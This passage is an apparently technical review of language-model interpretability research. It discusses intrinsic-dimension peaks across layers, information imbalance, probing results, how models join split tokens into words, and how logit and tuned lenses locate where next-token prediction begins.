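The edges of the main peak depend on a convention. Cheng and colleagues end it at the inflection point after the maximum, where the curve stops falling faster and faster and begins to level out. To find the start, they go back from the maximum to the last layer where the dimension is still at least as high as at the end point. Suppose the dimension at layers 6 to 16 is 20, 30, 42, 50, 52, 50, 45, 36, 30, 27 and 25. The fall is steepest on the way to layer 13, where the dimension is 36, so the peak ends there. It starts at layer 8, because layer 7 is below 36. Counting every layer above half the maximum would instead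 give a peak from layer 7 to layer 15, nine layers instead of six. Nothing in the model changes abruptly at layer 8 or layer 13. If a functional boundary falls within a layer or two of an edge, the match therefore depends on the convention, because another reasonable rule could move the edge.

The evidence that the peak exists is stronger than the evidence for where it begins and ends. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. The dimension then stayed low at all layers. Shuffled text is, if anything, more varied than real text, so the peak doesn't simply reflect variety in the input. The peak also develops through training. Untrained models don't have one, and in saved versions of Pythia from different points in training, the curve gets higher and more sharply peaked up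 to the last step, 143,000.

The height of the peak varies more than its position. The peak is lower for Bookcorpus than for the other two collections, perhaps because Bookcorpus's novels are all in lower case and less like the models' training text, but the peak starts at nearly the same layer. In the Pythia family, the height grows with model size, though not in proportion to the length of the vectors. Schulte and Rügamer say that TwoNN and related estimators underestimate the dimension by more as it rises, so a real difference between two high peaks could look smaller than it is.

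### Which texts stay neighbours

Two clouds can have the same dimension and still arrange the texts quite differently. To compare the arrangements, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance, a score that Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced for choosing among the many features of a dataset. One finds each text's nearest neighbour in cloud $A$, looks up that neighbour's rank in cloud $B$ (1 for the nearest, 2 for the next, and so on) and averages over all $N$ texts:

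$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

Here $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of text $j$ among the neighbours of text $i$ in cloud $A$. The factor of 2 makes the score about 1 when the clouds are unrelated, because the average rank is then about $N/2$. With 10,000 texts, a score of 0.1 means that a text's nearest neighbour in one cloud ranks 500th on average in the other.

The score depends on the direction of the comparison. Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of points that is broad along two axes, $x$ and $y$, and thin along a third. Points close in both $x$ and $y$ must be close in $x$, but points close in $x$ may be far apart in $y$. CKA would not detect this asymmetry because it gives the same value in both directions.

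Cheng and colleagues began by comparing each layer with the first. The imbalance peaked at roughly the same layers as the dimension, so texts that were neighbours in those layers were often far apart in the first. They take this as a sign that the model has moved beyond the surface form of the text. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. Near the input, the last token's vector contains little besides that token, so texts that end in the same word are neighbours, and almost any use of context would separate them.

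They also counted, for each layer, how many of the layers directly after it stay within an imbalance of 0.1. This number dips at the peak, which means the arrangement of texts there changes soon afterward.

For the comparison with the last layer, however, Cheng and colleagues found no clear relation between the imbalance and the main peak. If models switched from understanding the text to predicting the next token at the end of the peak, we would expect their vectors to start resembling the final ones at about that point. Instead, the models differ in what happens after the peak, and share only a rapid approach to the final arrangement close to the output. The peak is therefore better evidence of how models move away from their input than of when they begin to predict.

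Cheng and colleagues found low imbalance between the peaks of any two models, which means the models had arranged the texts in similar ways there. This includes OPT, so its late peak looks like the same phase in later layers. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, the models with the highest dimensions, predict neighbours in the other models better than the reverse, while the imbalance between Pythia and OPT is small in both directions. CKA gave broadly similar results. But some layers outside the peaks also matched across models, so a match alone does not identify the phase.

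### What the vectors contain

For evidence about function, Cheng and colleagues trained probes at every layer on five tasks from an older test collection. Two tasks test for surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 given words it contains. The other three each test whether the probe can detect one kind of alteration: two neighbouring words swapped, two clauses swapped, or a noun or verb replaced with a random word, as in "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility".

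Accuracy on sentence length starts to drop sharply at or just before the beginning of the peak. Accuracy on word content falls after the first few layers, most clearly while the dimension is rising, and then recovers somewhat after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it recovers because producing the output again requires information about concrete words. On the three damage tasks, accuracy climbs, levels off within the peak, and generally stays high afterwards. The accuracy of classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also levels off within the peak.

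Levelling off "within the peak" is weak evidence on its own. In the four typical models the peak covers more than 40% of the layers, so a curve that levelled off at a random layer would often do so inside it. OPT is a better test because its peak is shorter and later. In OPT, the damage probes also level off later, and sentence length stays easy to decode until the peak begins. So for these probes, the change in function moves with the peak, as predicted.

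I would put less weight on the result for sentence length, which may have another cause.

OPT is the only one of the five models that adds a vector for each token's absolute position to the input. The position of the last token is the length of the text, so OPT's early layers need almost no computation to represent that length. This explanation doesn't apply to the damage tasks.

The choice of tasks also calls for some caution. Cheng and colleagues left out five of the collection's ten tasks. Three were too easy at every layer to show any change. The other two, which ask about the depth and top-level structure of a sentence's grammatical tree, gave results they found hard to interpret. They suspect that the automatic parses behind those labels don't match how modern models handle grammar. They may well be right, but excluding these tasks leaves word order as the only purely syntactic test.

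Finally, Cheng and colleagues compared the peak with how well each model predicts text, measured by surprisal, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Across the 15 combinations of five models and three collections, an earlier start of the peak went with lower surprisal (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). A higher peak also tended to go with lower surprisal, though the correlation was only marginally significant (−0.46, p = 0.09). The researchers reason that a model that finishes analyzing its input early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

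The first correlation is less certain than its p-value implies, because the 15 points come from only five models. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.65 would have a p-value above 0.2. All three points with a very late peak also come from OPT, which differs from the other models in other ways too. All of this evidence is correlational, and Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension.

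### Later measurements

Other models have the peak too. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found it with TwoNN in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The layers with the highest dimension again broadly matched those where three syntactic and semantic probes did best. This replication shares two authors with the original study, so the early rise that Schulte and Rügamer saw in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B is more independent support. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and estimated the intrinsic dimension at 1% to 3% of the number of vector components.

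Baroni and colleagues also compared sentences that differ in a single respect. One set joined up to four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other used "that" to nest each clause inside the one before. In most of the models, the curves for the two sets ran together through the early layers and separated during the peak or just before it, and the curve for the nested sentences stayed higher from then on. In Qwen, they separated considerably earlier. Since the words are almost identical, the difference must come from how the models process the structure.

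Two other comparisons gave less clear results. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher dimension than sentences with the clause at the end, but only until the peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared or, in four of the six models, reversed. Sentences in which a clause could describe either of two people generally had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones, and this pattern did not change at the peak. So the peak coincides with a change in how models handle nesting, but not in how they handle every kind of difficulty in a sentence.

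### Meaning in the peak or after it

An earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), reached a different conclusion about where meaning appears. It used TwoNN on ESM-2, a family of protein sequence models, and on iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel. The dimension peaks early in both. In the three protein models studied, it reached about 20, 25 and 32, then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half the layers.

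To locate meaning in the protein models, Valeriani and colleagues looked for remote relatives, proteins that share a structure and an ancestor but whose sequences now differ greatly. At each layer they measured what share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were remote relatives. This share grew steadily during the peak, levelled off at about 80% on the low plateau after it, and fell to 40% at the last hidden layer. In the image models, neighbours most often showed the same kind of object at a relative depth of about 0.4, close to where the dimension reaches its low point after the first peak. They concluded that the layers richest in meaning are those where the dimension is low.

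They had only preliminary results for language. In Llama-2-70B, the dimension had three peaks, and neighbouring sentences most often had the same sentiment at the dip between the first two. Cheng and colleagues also tested sentiment, but their classifiers' performance levelled off inside the peak. The two papers disagree even though Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio co-wrote both.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from the methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence instead of using the last token's vector, and they judged meaning by nearest neighbours rather than with a trained probe.

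The second difference seems more important. A trained probe can pick out a few useful directions and ignore the rest, but nearest neighbours depend on all directions, so sentiment has to account for much of the distance between texts before neighbours will share it. When the dimension is high, many other differences contribute to those distances. A probe could therefore find a review's sentiment during the peak, even if neighbours begin to share it only after the other differences have shrunk. The high accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' probes after the peak is consistent with this.

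Averaging probably matters less. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, English sentences and their Italian translations, and measured the information imbalance between the two sets of vectors. The imbalance was lowest in the central layers whether they used the last token, an average of several tokens or all of those tokens concatenated. Averages gave the lowest values, so meaning seems to be spread over many tokens. The region of lowest imbalance includes a relative depth of about 0.6, roughly where the peak ends in four of Cheng and colleagues' models. Without a dimension curve for DeepSeek-V3 itself, we can't use this result to choose between the two accounts.

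Some of the newer evidence favours Valeriani and colleagues, and differences in classifiers don't explain all of it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses short sequences that follow patterns such as ABAB or ABBA, built from two non-overlapping sets of symbols. The dimension fell in the middle layers, while a trained probe became better at identifying the pattern and the vectors for the two sets of symbols became more alike. Such abstract patterns may take longer to work out than the word order of a sentence. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) likewise finds that two models' vectors for image captions predict brain activity best just after the last high-dimensional phase.

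Some of the remaining distance comes from how the end of the peak is defined. Cheng and colleagues count the first part of the descent as part of the peak, and Valeriani and colleagues describe meaning as emerging while the dimension falls. A probe that levels off shortly after the maximum would fit both descriptions. But the choice between the start and the end of the peak matters a great deal for locating a functional boundary, because they are about 13 layers apart in four of the five models.

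## Where detokenization ends and whether geometry marks it

We can't compare the ID peak with the first boundary without knowing where that boundary is, and Lad and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle this. Busigin and Pinter found a more precise test that uses words a model can read in two ways. Llama2-7B has a single token for "table", but an experimenter can also feed it the pieces "ta" and "ble". If the model joins the pieces properly, its vector at "ble" should end up close to the one it computes for the whole word.

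They measure this closeness, which they call canonicity, as the cosine similarity between the two vectors at layer 30. This is the second-to-last of the model's 32 layers, which are numbered from 0, and comes just before the last layer reshapes the vectors for prediction. Canonicity is a good guide to what the model predicts next. The model's top prediction after a split word matches its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

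### Attention, then the MLP

To find which components join the pieces of a split word, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that work with splits that fail. In 6,409 pairs, the two words share their last piece, as in "po-or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err-or" (0.48). In another 6,254, they share their first piece, as in "fo-lder" (0.94) and "fo-od" (0.51).

They then used activation patching, which means copying one component's output from one run of the model into another. They copied it from the successful word to the failed one, at the second piece, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the copied vector contains what matters, a model reading "err-or" should end up with a vector close to the one for "poor". If $c$ is the similarity to that target, the score is

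$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

For pairs with the same last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1, the model's second layer, raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits reach 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer. For pairs with the same first piece, the same patch closed only 1%, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%.

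Since attention matters only when the first pieces differ, it must be moving information about the first piece to the position of the second. The MLP then combines that information with the second piece.

Busigin and Pinter tested whether early attention matters this much for any two neighbouring tokens. They used pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", which contain no split words to join. On a measure that works for both kinds of input, the attention patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for phrases.

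The joining is a matter of degree. The three attention heads that matter most write vectors that point only very slightly towards the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take the lack of a sudden jump as evidence against the MLP looking the word up in a stored list. Canonicity was already 0.78 with the MLP's output at zero, so other components account for much of it.

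Longer words take a few more layers to detokenize. In Llama2-7B, the vector at the last piece of a two-piece word contains most of the information needed to represent the word by layer 2, and the vector at the last piece of a six-piece word does by layer 6. Information moves through the pieces in between, reaching each one about a layer later than the piece before it.

### The effect of position encoding

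Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on twelve models from eight families and found both steps in all of them. The number of layers detokenization took depended on how the model encodes token order. GPT-2 and OPT add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's embedding. Most newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares so that the comparison depends on how far apart two tokens are. Busigin and Pinter report that detokenization takes 1 to 5 layers in rotary models and 5 to 10 in models with learned absolute positions.

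For eight of the twelve models, the table gives the first layer where copying the whole vector at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
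| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

BLOOM's method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. BLOOM resembles the rotary models for short words and the others for long ones.

No two models in the set differ only in their position encoding. The closest comparison is between GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share training data and a tokenizer. GPT-J joins two pieces by layer 1 and GPT-Neo by layer 5. GPT-J is also much larger, but size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Pythia-410M is smaller than both and joins them by layer 3.

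Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can find the preceding token directly, while a model with absolute positions must first identify it. They haven't tested this explanation, and an analysis of GPT-2's weights makes it look incomplete.

### Traces in GPT-2's weights

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* examines the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running any text through it. This is possible because the layer's input is so simple. Each vector is a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector $p$, divided by a normalizing factor $\sigma$. For one head, the score that decides how much token $i$ attends to an earlier token $j$ is

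$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j},$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's trained weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and three of them matter for joining tokens.

The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ measures how strongly one token attracts another, regardless of their positions in the text. We can compute it for every token in the vocabulary with "iens" as the current token. In head 7, " sap" scores highest, which makes "sapiens", and "Al" scores second, which makes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top five tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

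To test this more broadly, the researchers compared the scores with how often pairs of tokens occur together in a large collection of web text. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Head 7 reached 0.88, but Head 1 reached only 0.40 because its scores are highest when the two tokens are identical.

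The other two terms, $p_i W p_j^\top$ and $b\,p_j^\top$, depend only on position, apart from the normalization. Together they give nearby tokens much higher scores than distant ones. On real text, head 7's attention followed the curve these terms predict, while head 1 mostly attended to the current token.

GPT-2 can favour nearby tokens in its first layer, even with learned absolute positions. So if such models take longer to join words, this can't simply be because they need several layers to identify nearby tokens. Picking out exactly the preceding token may be harder, or the models may differ in how they use the positional information.

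Signs that a model joins tokens in its first layer don't mean that the word is ready soon afterwards. In GPT-2 XL, copying the whole vector after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap, compared with 60.5% in Llama2-7B. GPT-2's weights show where detokenization can begin, but not where it ends or how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

### When a word counts as finished

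Patching finds the layer where a vector contains enough information for the rest of the model to complete the word. Other methods detect the completed word itself, usually at a later layer. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) applied several of these methods to Llama2-7B in *From Tokens to Words*.

In layers 1 and 2, the last piece of a split word attends more to the token before it than a one-token word does. A classifier begins to distinguish real words from shuffled pieces between layers 2 and 6, and reaches its highest accuracy, 89%, in layer 13. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best, giving the correct word 64% of the time. When they artificially split one-token words, the last piece's vector matched the whole word's input embedding with high accuracy from about layer 8, and accuracy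 peaked near layer 15.

The first boundary in this one model could therefore be anywhere from layer 2 to layer 15. Part of this spread comes from the tests using different words. Busigin and Pinter can test only words that also exist as one token, because they need the whole-word vector for comparison. The prompt test covers words that the tokenizer always splits, and the model could not repeat 22.6% of them from any layer.

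Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that in the early layers of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, information about the individual tokens rapidly disappears at the end of a multi-token word or name.

Some of these changes are visible in the geometry if one knows which words to compare. Busigin and Pinter averaged the early-layer vectors of split words separately for the fifth with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new word's position along it predicts whether the model will join the pieces successfully. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences.

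Leaving out the middle 60% of words makes this task easier. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. The two groups separate early, but finding the direction that separates them requires knowing how canonical each word becomes at the end of the model. An estimate of intrinsic dimension does not use this information.

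One geometric test found no rise or fall in performance across layers, common to all the models tested, that could mark the end of detokenization. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) added the vectors of a word's two pieces, applied a single rotation to all the sums to fit them as closely as possible to the whole-word vectors, and checked whether the nearest whole word was the right one. When the pieces went through the model separately, Gemma 2 and Aya-expanse did well even in late layers, while Falcon and Qwen2.5 did well in early layers but worse in later ones. The two Llama models did moderately well only at the embedding layer. When both pieces went through together, the Llama models did well in their middle layers instead.

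### Words and the rise in dimension

Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B are among both the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied and the twelve that Busigin and Pinter studied. Neither paper measured both where detokenization ends and how the geometry changes, so any match between the two must be inferred from separate experiments. The papers' layer numbers may also differ by one because of how each paper counts layers.

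| Model | 2 pieces joined | 4 pieces joined | ID peak starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | About layer 6 or 7 |
| OPT-6.7B | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | About layer 17 |

In both Pythia and OPT, the peak in dimension starts after the model has joined two-piece words, and both happen later in OPT. This fits the idea that the dimension rises once words are complete. But the peak starts three or four layers after two-piece words are joined in Pythia, and about seven layers after in OPT. For four-piece words, the gap is at most one layer in Pythia and about three in OPT. So completing words can't be the only thing that determines when the peak starts.

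The order is also less clear than it looks in the table. Cheng and colleagues define a peak as starting after the dimension has already risen part of the way, so in Pythia the rise may well overlap with the joining of longer words. Estimates of the first boundary in Llama2-7B range from layer 2 to layer 15, so almost any geometric event in the first half of the model could match one of them. Early layers also contain other candidates, such as the massive activation, an extremely large vector that usually appears on the first token.

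Experiments with shuffled text better test whether joining tokens into words causes the rise. Cheng and colleagues found no comparable peak for shuffled text, although the models probably still had words to assemble. The researchers counted length in typographic tokens, which are units of the printed text rather than the model's own tokens, so their shuffling probably left most words whole.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, shuffled whole words within each sentence to remove the meaning but keep the vocabulary. They had generated the sentences from a fixed pattern of word types and controlled how freely the words could combine. In one version, for example, they chose each adjective and noun independently, and in another they chose neighbouring words as fixed pairs.

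In fully trained models, intrinsic dimension reflected the variety of meaningful word combinations, while the number of linear directions needed to cover 99% of the variation reflected the variety of word strings, meaningful or not. The height of the dimension curve therefore seems to depend on how words combine, which is a different process from assembling each word from its tokens.

Common function words are usually single tokens, so they need no joining, yet the dimension of their representations also rises. Vallisa and colleagues found that this dimension peaks in Gemma-2-2B at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13. The model joins two-piece words by layer 2 and four-piece words by layer 5. Vallisa and colleagues measured dimension among the tokens of a single document, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of many texts, so the peaks in the two studies need not coincide.

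The most plausible reading is that the rise mostly follows detokenization, because a model can relate words to each other more easily once it has joined their pieces, but that the joining does not itself produce the rise. Even this may overstate the connection. If learned absolute positions slow OPT in bringing together information from different tokens, they could delay both the joining of pieces and the combining of words, even if neither depends on the other.

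BLOOM-7B1 would help separate these explanations, because it joins the pieces of two-piece words by layer 5 but those of four-piece words only by layer 17. If the dimension rises only after the model has joined a word's pieces, it should rise in much later layers at the end of four-piece words than of two-piece words.

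## When prediction begins depends on how it is read

The middle boundary, where feature building ends and prediction ensembling begins, seems easier to locate than the end of detokenization. Lad and colleagues put it at a relative depth of about 0.5, partly because the entropy of the logit lens's predictions starts to fall there. But the entropy before that point would also be high if the model already had a prediction in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

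### A correct prediction that looks like a guess

Suppose a toy model has vectors with two components and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog". Leaving normalization aside, the first component is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so a vector with two equal components always gives each token a probability of 50%.

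Suppose that after an early layer the vector is (2, 2) whenever the next token is "cat" and (−2, −2) whenever it is "dog". The two cases are already perfectly separate, yet the logit lens gives 50% for each token in both, which is the highest possible entropy. Later layers then turn the vector 45 degrees clockwise, and the model predicts the right token with a probability of 94%. A tuned lens can learn the same turn:

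$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.83\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2.83\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Next token | Early vector | "cat" under the logit lens | "cat" under the tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 2) | 50% | 94% |
| dog | (−2, −2) | 50% | 6% |

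If the early vectors had pointed exactly opposite to the final ones, the logit lens would have given the wrong token 94% of the time.

Both readings are useful because the tuned lens shows that a layer's vector already contains the information, while the logit lens shows that the model still has to transform it before the output matrix can use it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close each layer's vector is to giving the answer directly, not what it would become after further processing.

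The tuned lens's offset also helps. Belrose and colleagues point out that the remaining layers' additions may be far from zero on average, and the offset can supply that average. To check whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model, they found the directions at layer 18 of Pythia-410M whose removal most changed the lens's output. The effects of removing those directions from the model closely tracked the effects on the lens (rank correlation 0.89).

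The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia-12B's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training the model settled on that answer. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Examples the model learned later in training therefore tended to need more layers under the tuned lens but fewer under the logit lens.

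How much this affects a boundary depends on how the start of prediction is defined. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
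| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

If prediction begins when accuracy reaches a quarter of its final value, it begins at layer 3 with the tuned lens and at layer 7 with the logit lens. If the threshold is half the final value, it begins at layers 8 and 9, respectively. Both accuracy curves also become much steeper at layer 8. So the choice of lens has a large effect on where the first signs of a prediction appear, but much less on where most of the improvement happens.

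Larger models show the same early gap between the lenses. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the logit lens with a trained lens on two 32-billion-parameter models and concludes that information about the next token is present from the earliest layers but not aligned with the output matrix. Using similar linear maps, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) found in *Jump to Conclusions* that GPT-2 often predicts its final output in early layers.

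### What the early layers guess

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) examined these early predictions in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by applying the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and grouped each layer's top prediction by how common the token is. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

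Most of these guesses change by the final layer. In Pythia, almost 80% of the first layer's guesses from the ten most common tokens differ from the final prediction, and so do nearly all of its guesses from outside the 1,000 most common. The paper gives the overall share of revised early guesses as more than 80% in its introduction and roughly 60% to 80% later. The Pythia figures suggest 80% to 85% for the first layer.

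With the logit lens, by contrast, most early guesses come from outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing to decode early layers. Tens of thousands of tokens are outside the top 1,000, so a roughly random guess would usually be one of them.

The tuned lens could have its own bias, however. If a vector held no information about the next token, the lens would do best in training by outputting the average of the model's final distributions, in which the top token would be a very common one. The lens's learned offset could produce this average without any contribution from the vector. Gupta and colleagues found that the lens's average probability for each token matches the model's, but this would also be true of a lens that always output the average.

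In their other, stronger check, they trained a lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still its second most frequent early guess. The check covers only one token, but the figures from *Darkness Visible* also suggest that the early layers contribute something. Always guessing "the" would be right about 4% to 5% of the time in Wikipedia, while the tuned lens is right 3.5% of the time from the embedding alone and 9.0% after one layer.

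Gupta and colleagues argue that easier predictions need fewer layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, a determiner such as "the" first becomes the top prediction at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. Some of that gap comes from the measurement, because a lens that outputs "the" by default will match the model's final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the".

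Default guesses don't explain the results for factual questions as easily. Single-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12, so "City" in "New York City" would need far fewer layers than "New". These figures include only questions that the models answered correctly.

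For questions with fixed options, the valid answers reach the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the choice between them comes later. Gupta and colleagues also have evidence for this that doesn't depend on a lens. They took a vector from a run in which the model was about to name the sentiment of a sentence, and copied it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one.

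In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens showed the change too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among its top predictions.

Lad and colleagues describe feature building as a stage with little progress towards the next token. For content words, the guess-then-refine account mostly describes the same behaviour in different terms. The early guess is usually wrong, and in *Darkness Visible* the tuned lens's accuracy rises by less than one percentage point per layer between layers 1 and 5, compared with about five per layer later on. The two accounts conflict for common function words, which are often already predicted correctly in layers where the four-stage scheme implies hardly any prediction. These words make up a large share of ordinary text, so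 "little progress" is best read as an average over tokens that behave very differently.

### From later tokens to the current one

Another way to find the boundary is to test how the model uses each layer's output. The model predicts the next token from the vector at each position, and attention at later positions also draws on that vector. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested which of these two uses each layer serves, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school maths problems.

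They ran each problem normally and then again with one layer skipped. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters a later layer $\ell$ in the normal run and $\bar h_\ell$ is its counterpart in the altered run, the effect on that layer is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell) - (\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means that skipping the earlier layer doesn't change what the later layer adds. To isolate the effect on later tokens, they skipped the earlier layer only up to a chosen position and measured the change only at positions after it.

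Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did at those positions, but skipping one in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. The second finding is convincing because Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over all positions and problems, so even the most affected token changed little.

Skipping a late layer changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did, but had little effect on the layers that followed. The layers in the second half therefore seem to each adjust the current prediction without building much on one another. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that neighbouring MLPs write in nearly unrelated directions after the midpoint.

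Several other measurements change at about the same depth. Most layers before the middle partly cancel what is already in the residual stream, and most later layers strengthen it. The logit lens's prediction also starts to approach the model's final prediction there. The layers' additions shrink relative to the stream too, but this is weaker evidence because the stream grows with depth, so an addition of the same size becomes a smaller fraction of it.

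These experiments locate the point where a layer's computation stops mattering for later tokens, but prediction may begin at a different layer. A model could start predicting at layer 20 and continue preparing information for later tokens until layer 40. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behave like the 70B model, but the effect is weaker in the Qwen 3 family. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly use what other early layers computed at earlier positions, and the model starts combining information across positions only at around layer 40.

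Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, distinguish between the layer after which the earlier tokens need no more processing and the layer after which the last token no longer needs them. They asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of countries. In one experiment they froze the earlier tokens' vectors at some layer, so that all later layers used the same vectors, and in another they replaced them with random vectors of the same length. Freezing did no harm from about layer 16 onwards, while random vectors did no harm only in roughly the last 30% of the layers. So the earlier tokens need no more processing after the midpoint, but the last token continues to use them for several more layers.

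The result also depends on the task. From layer 16 onward, the maths model Llemma-7B again needed no further processing of the earlier tokens to add single-digit numbers, but random vectors lowered its accuracy until the last tenth of the layers.

### How far the boundary moves

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) applied three definitions of when prediction begins to the same models and texts, so the differences between the results come from the definition alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HellaSwag, the layers change from cancelling to strengthening at a relative depth of 0.64. The KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum at 0.93, and the two predictions start to share more than 30% of their top five tokens at 0.96. The earliest and latest of these points are nine layers apart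 in a 28-layer model.

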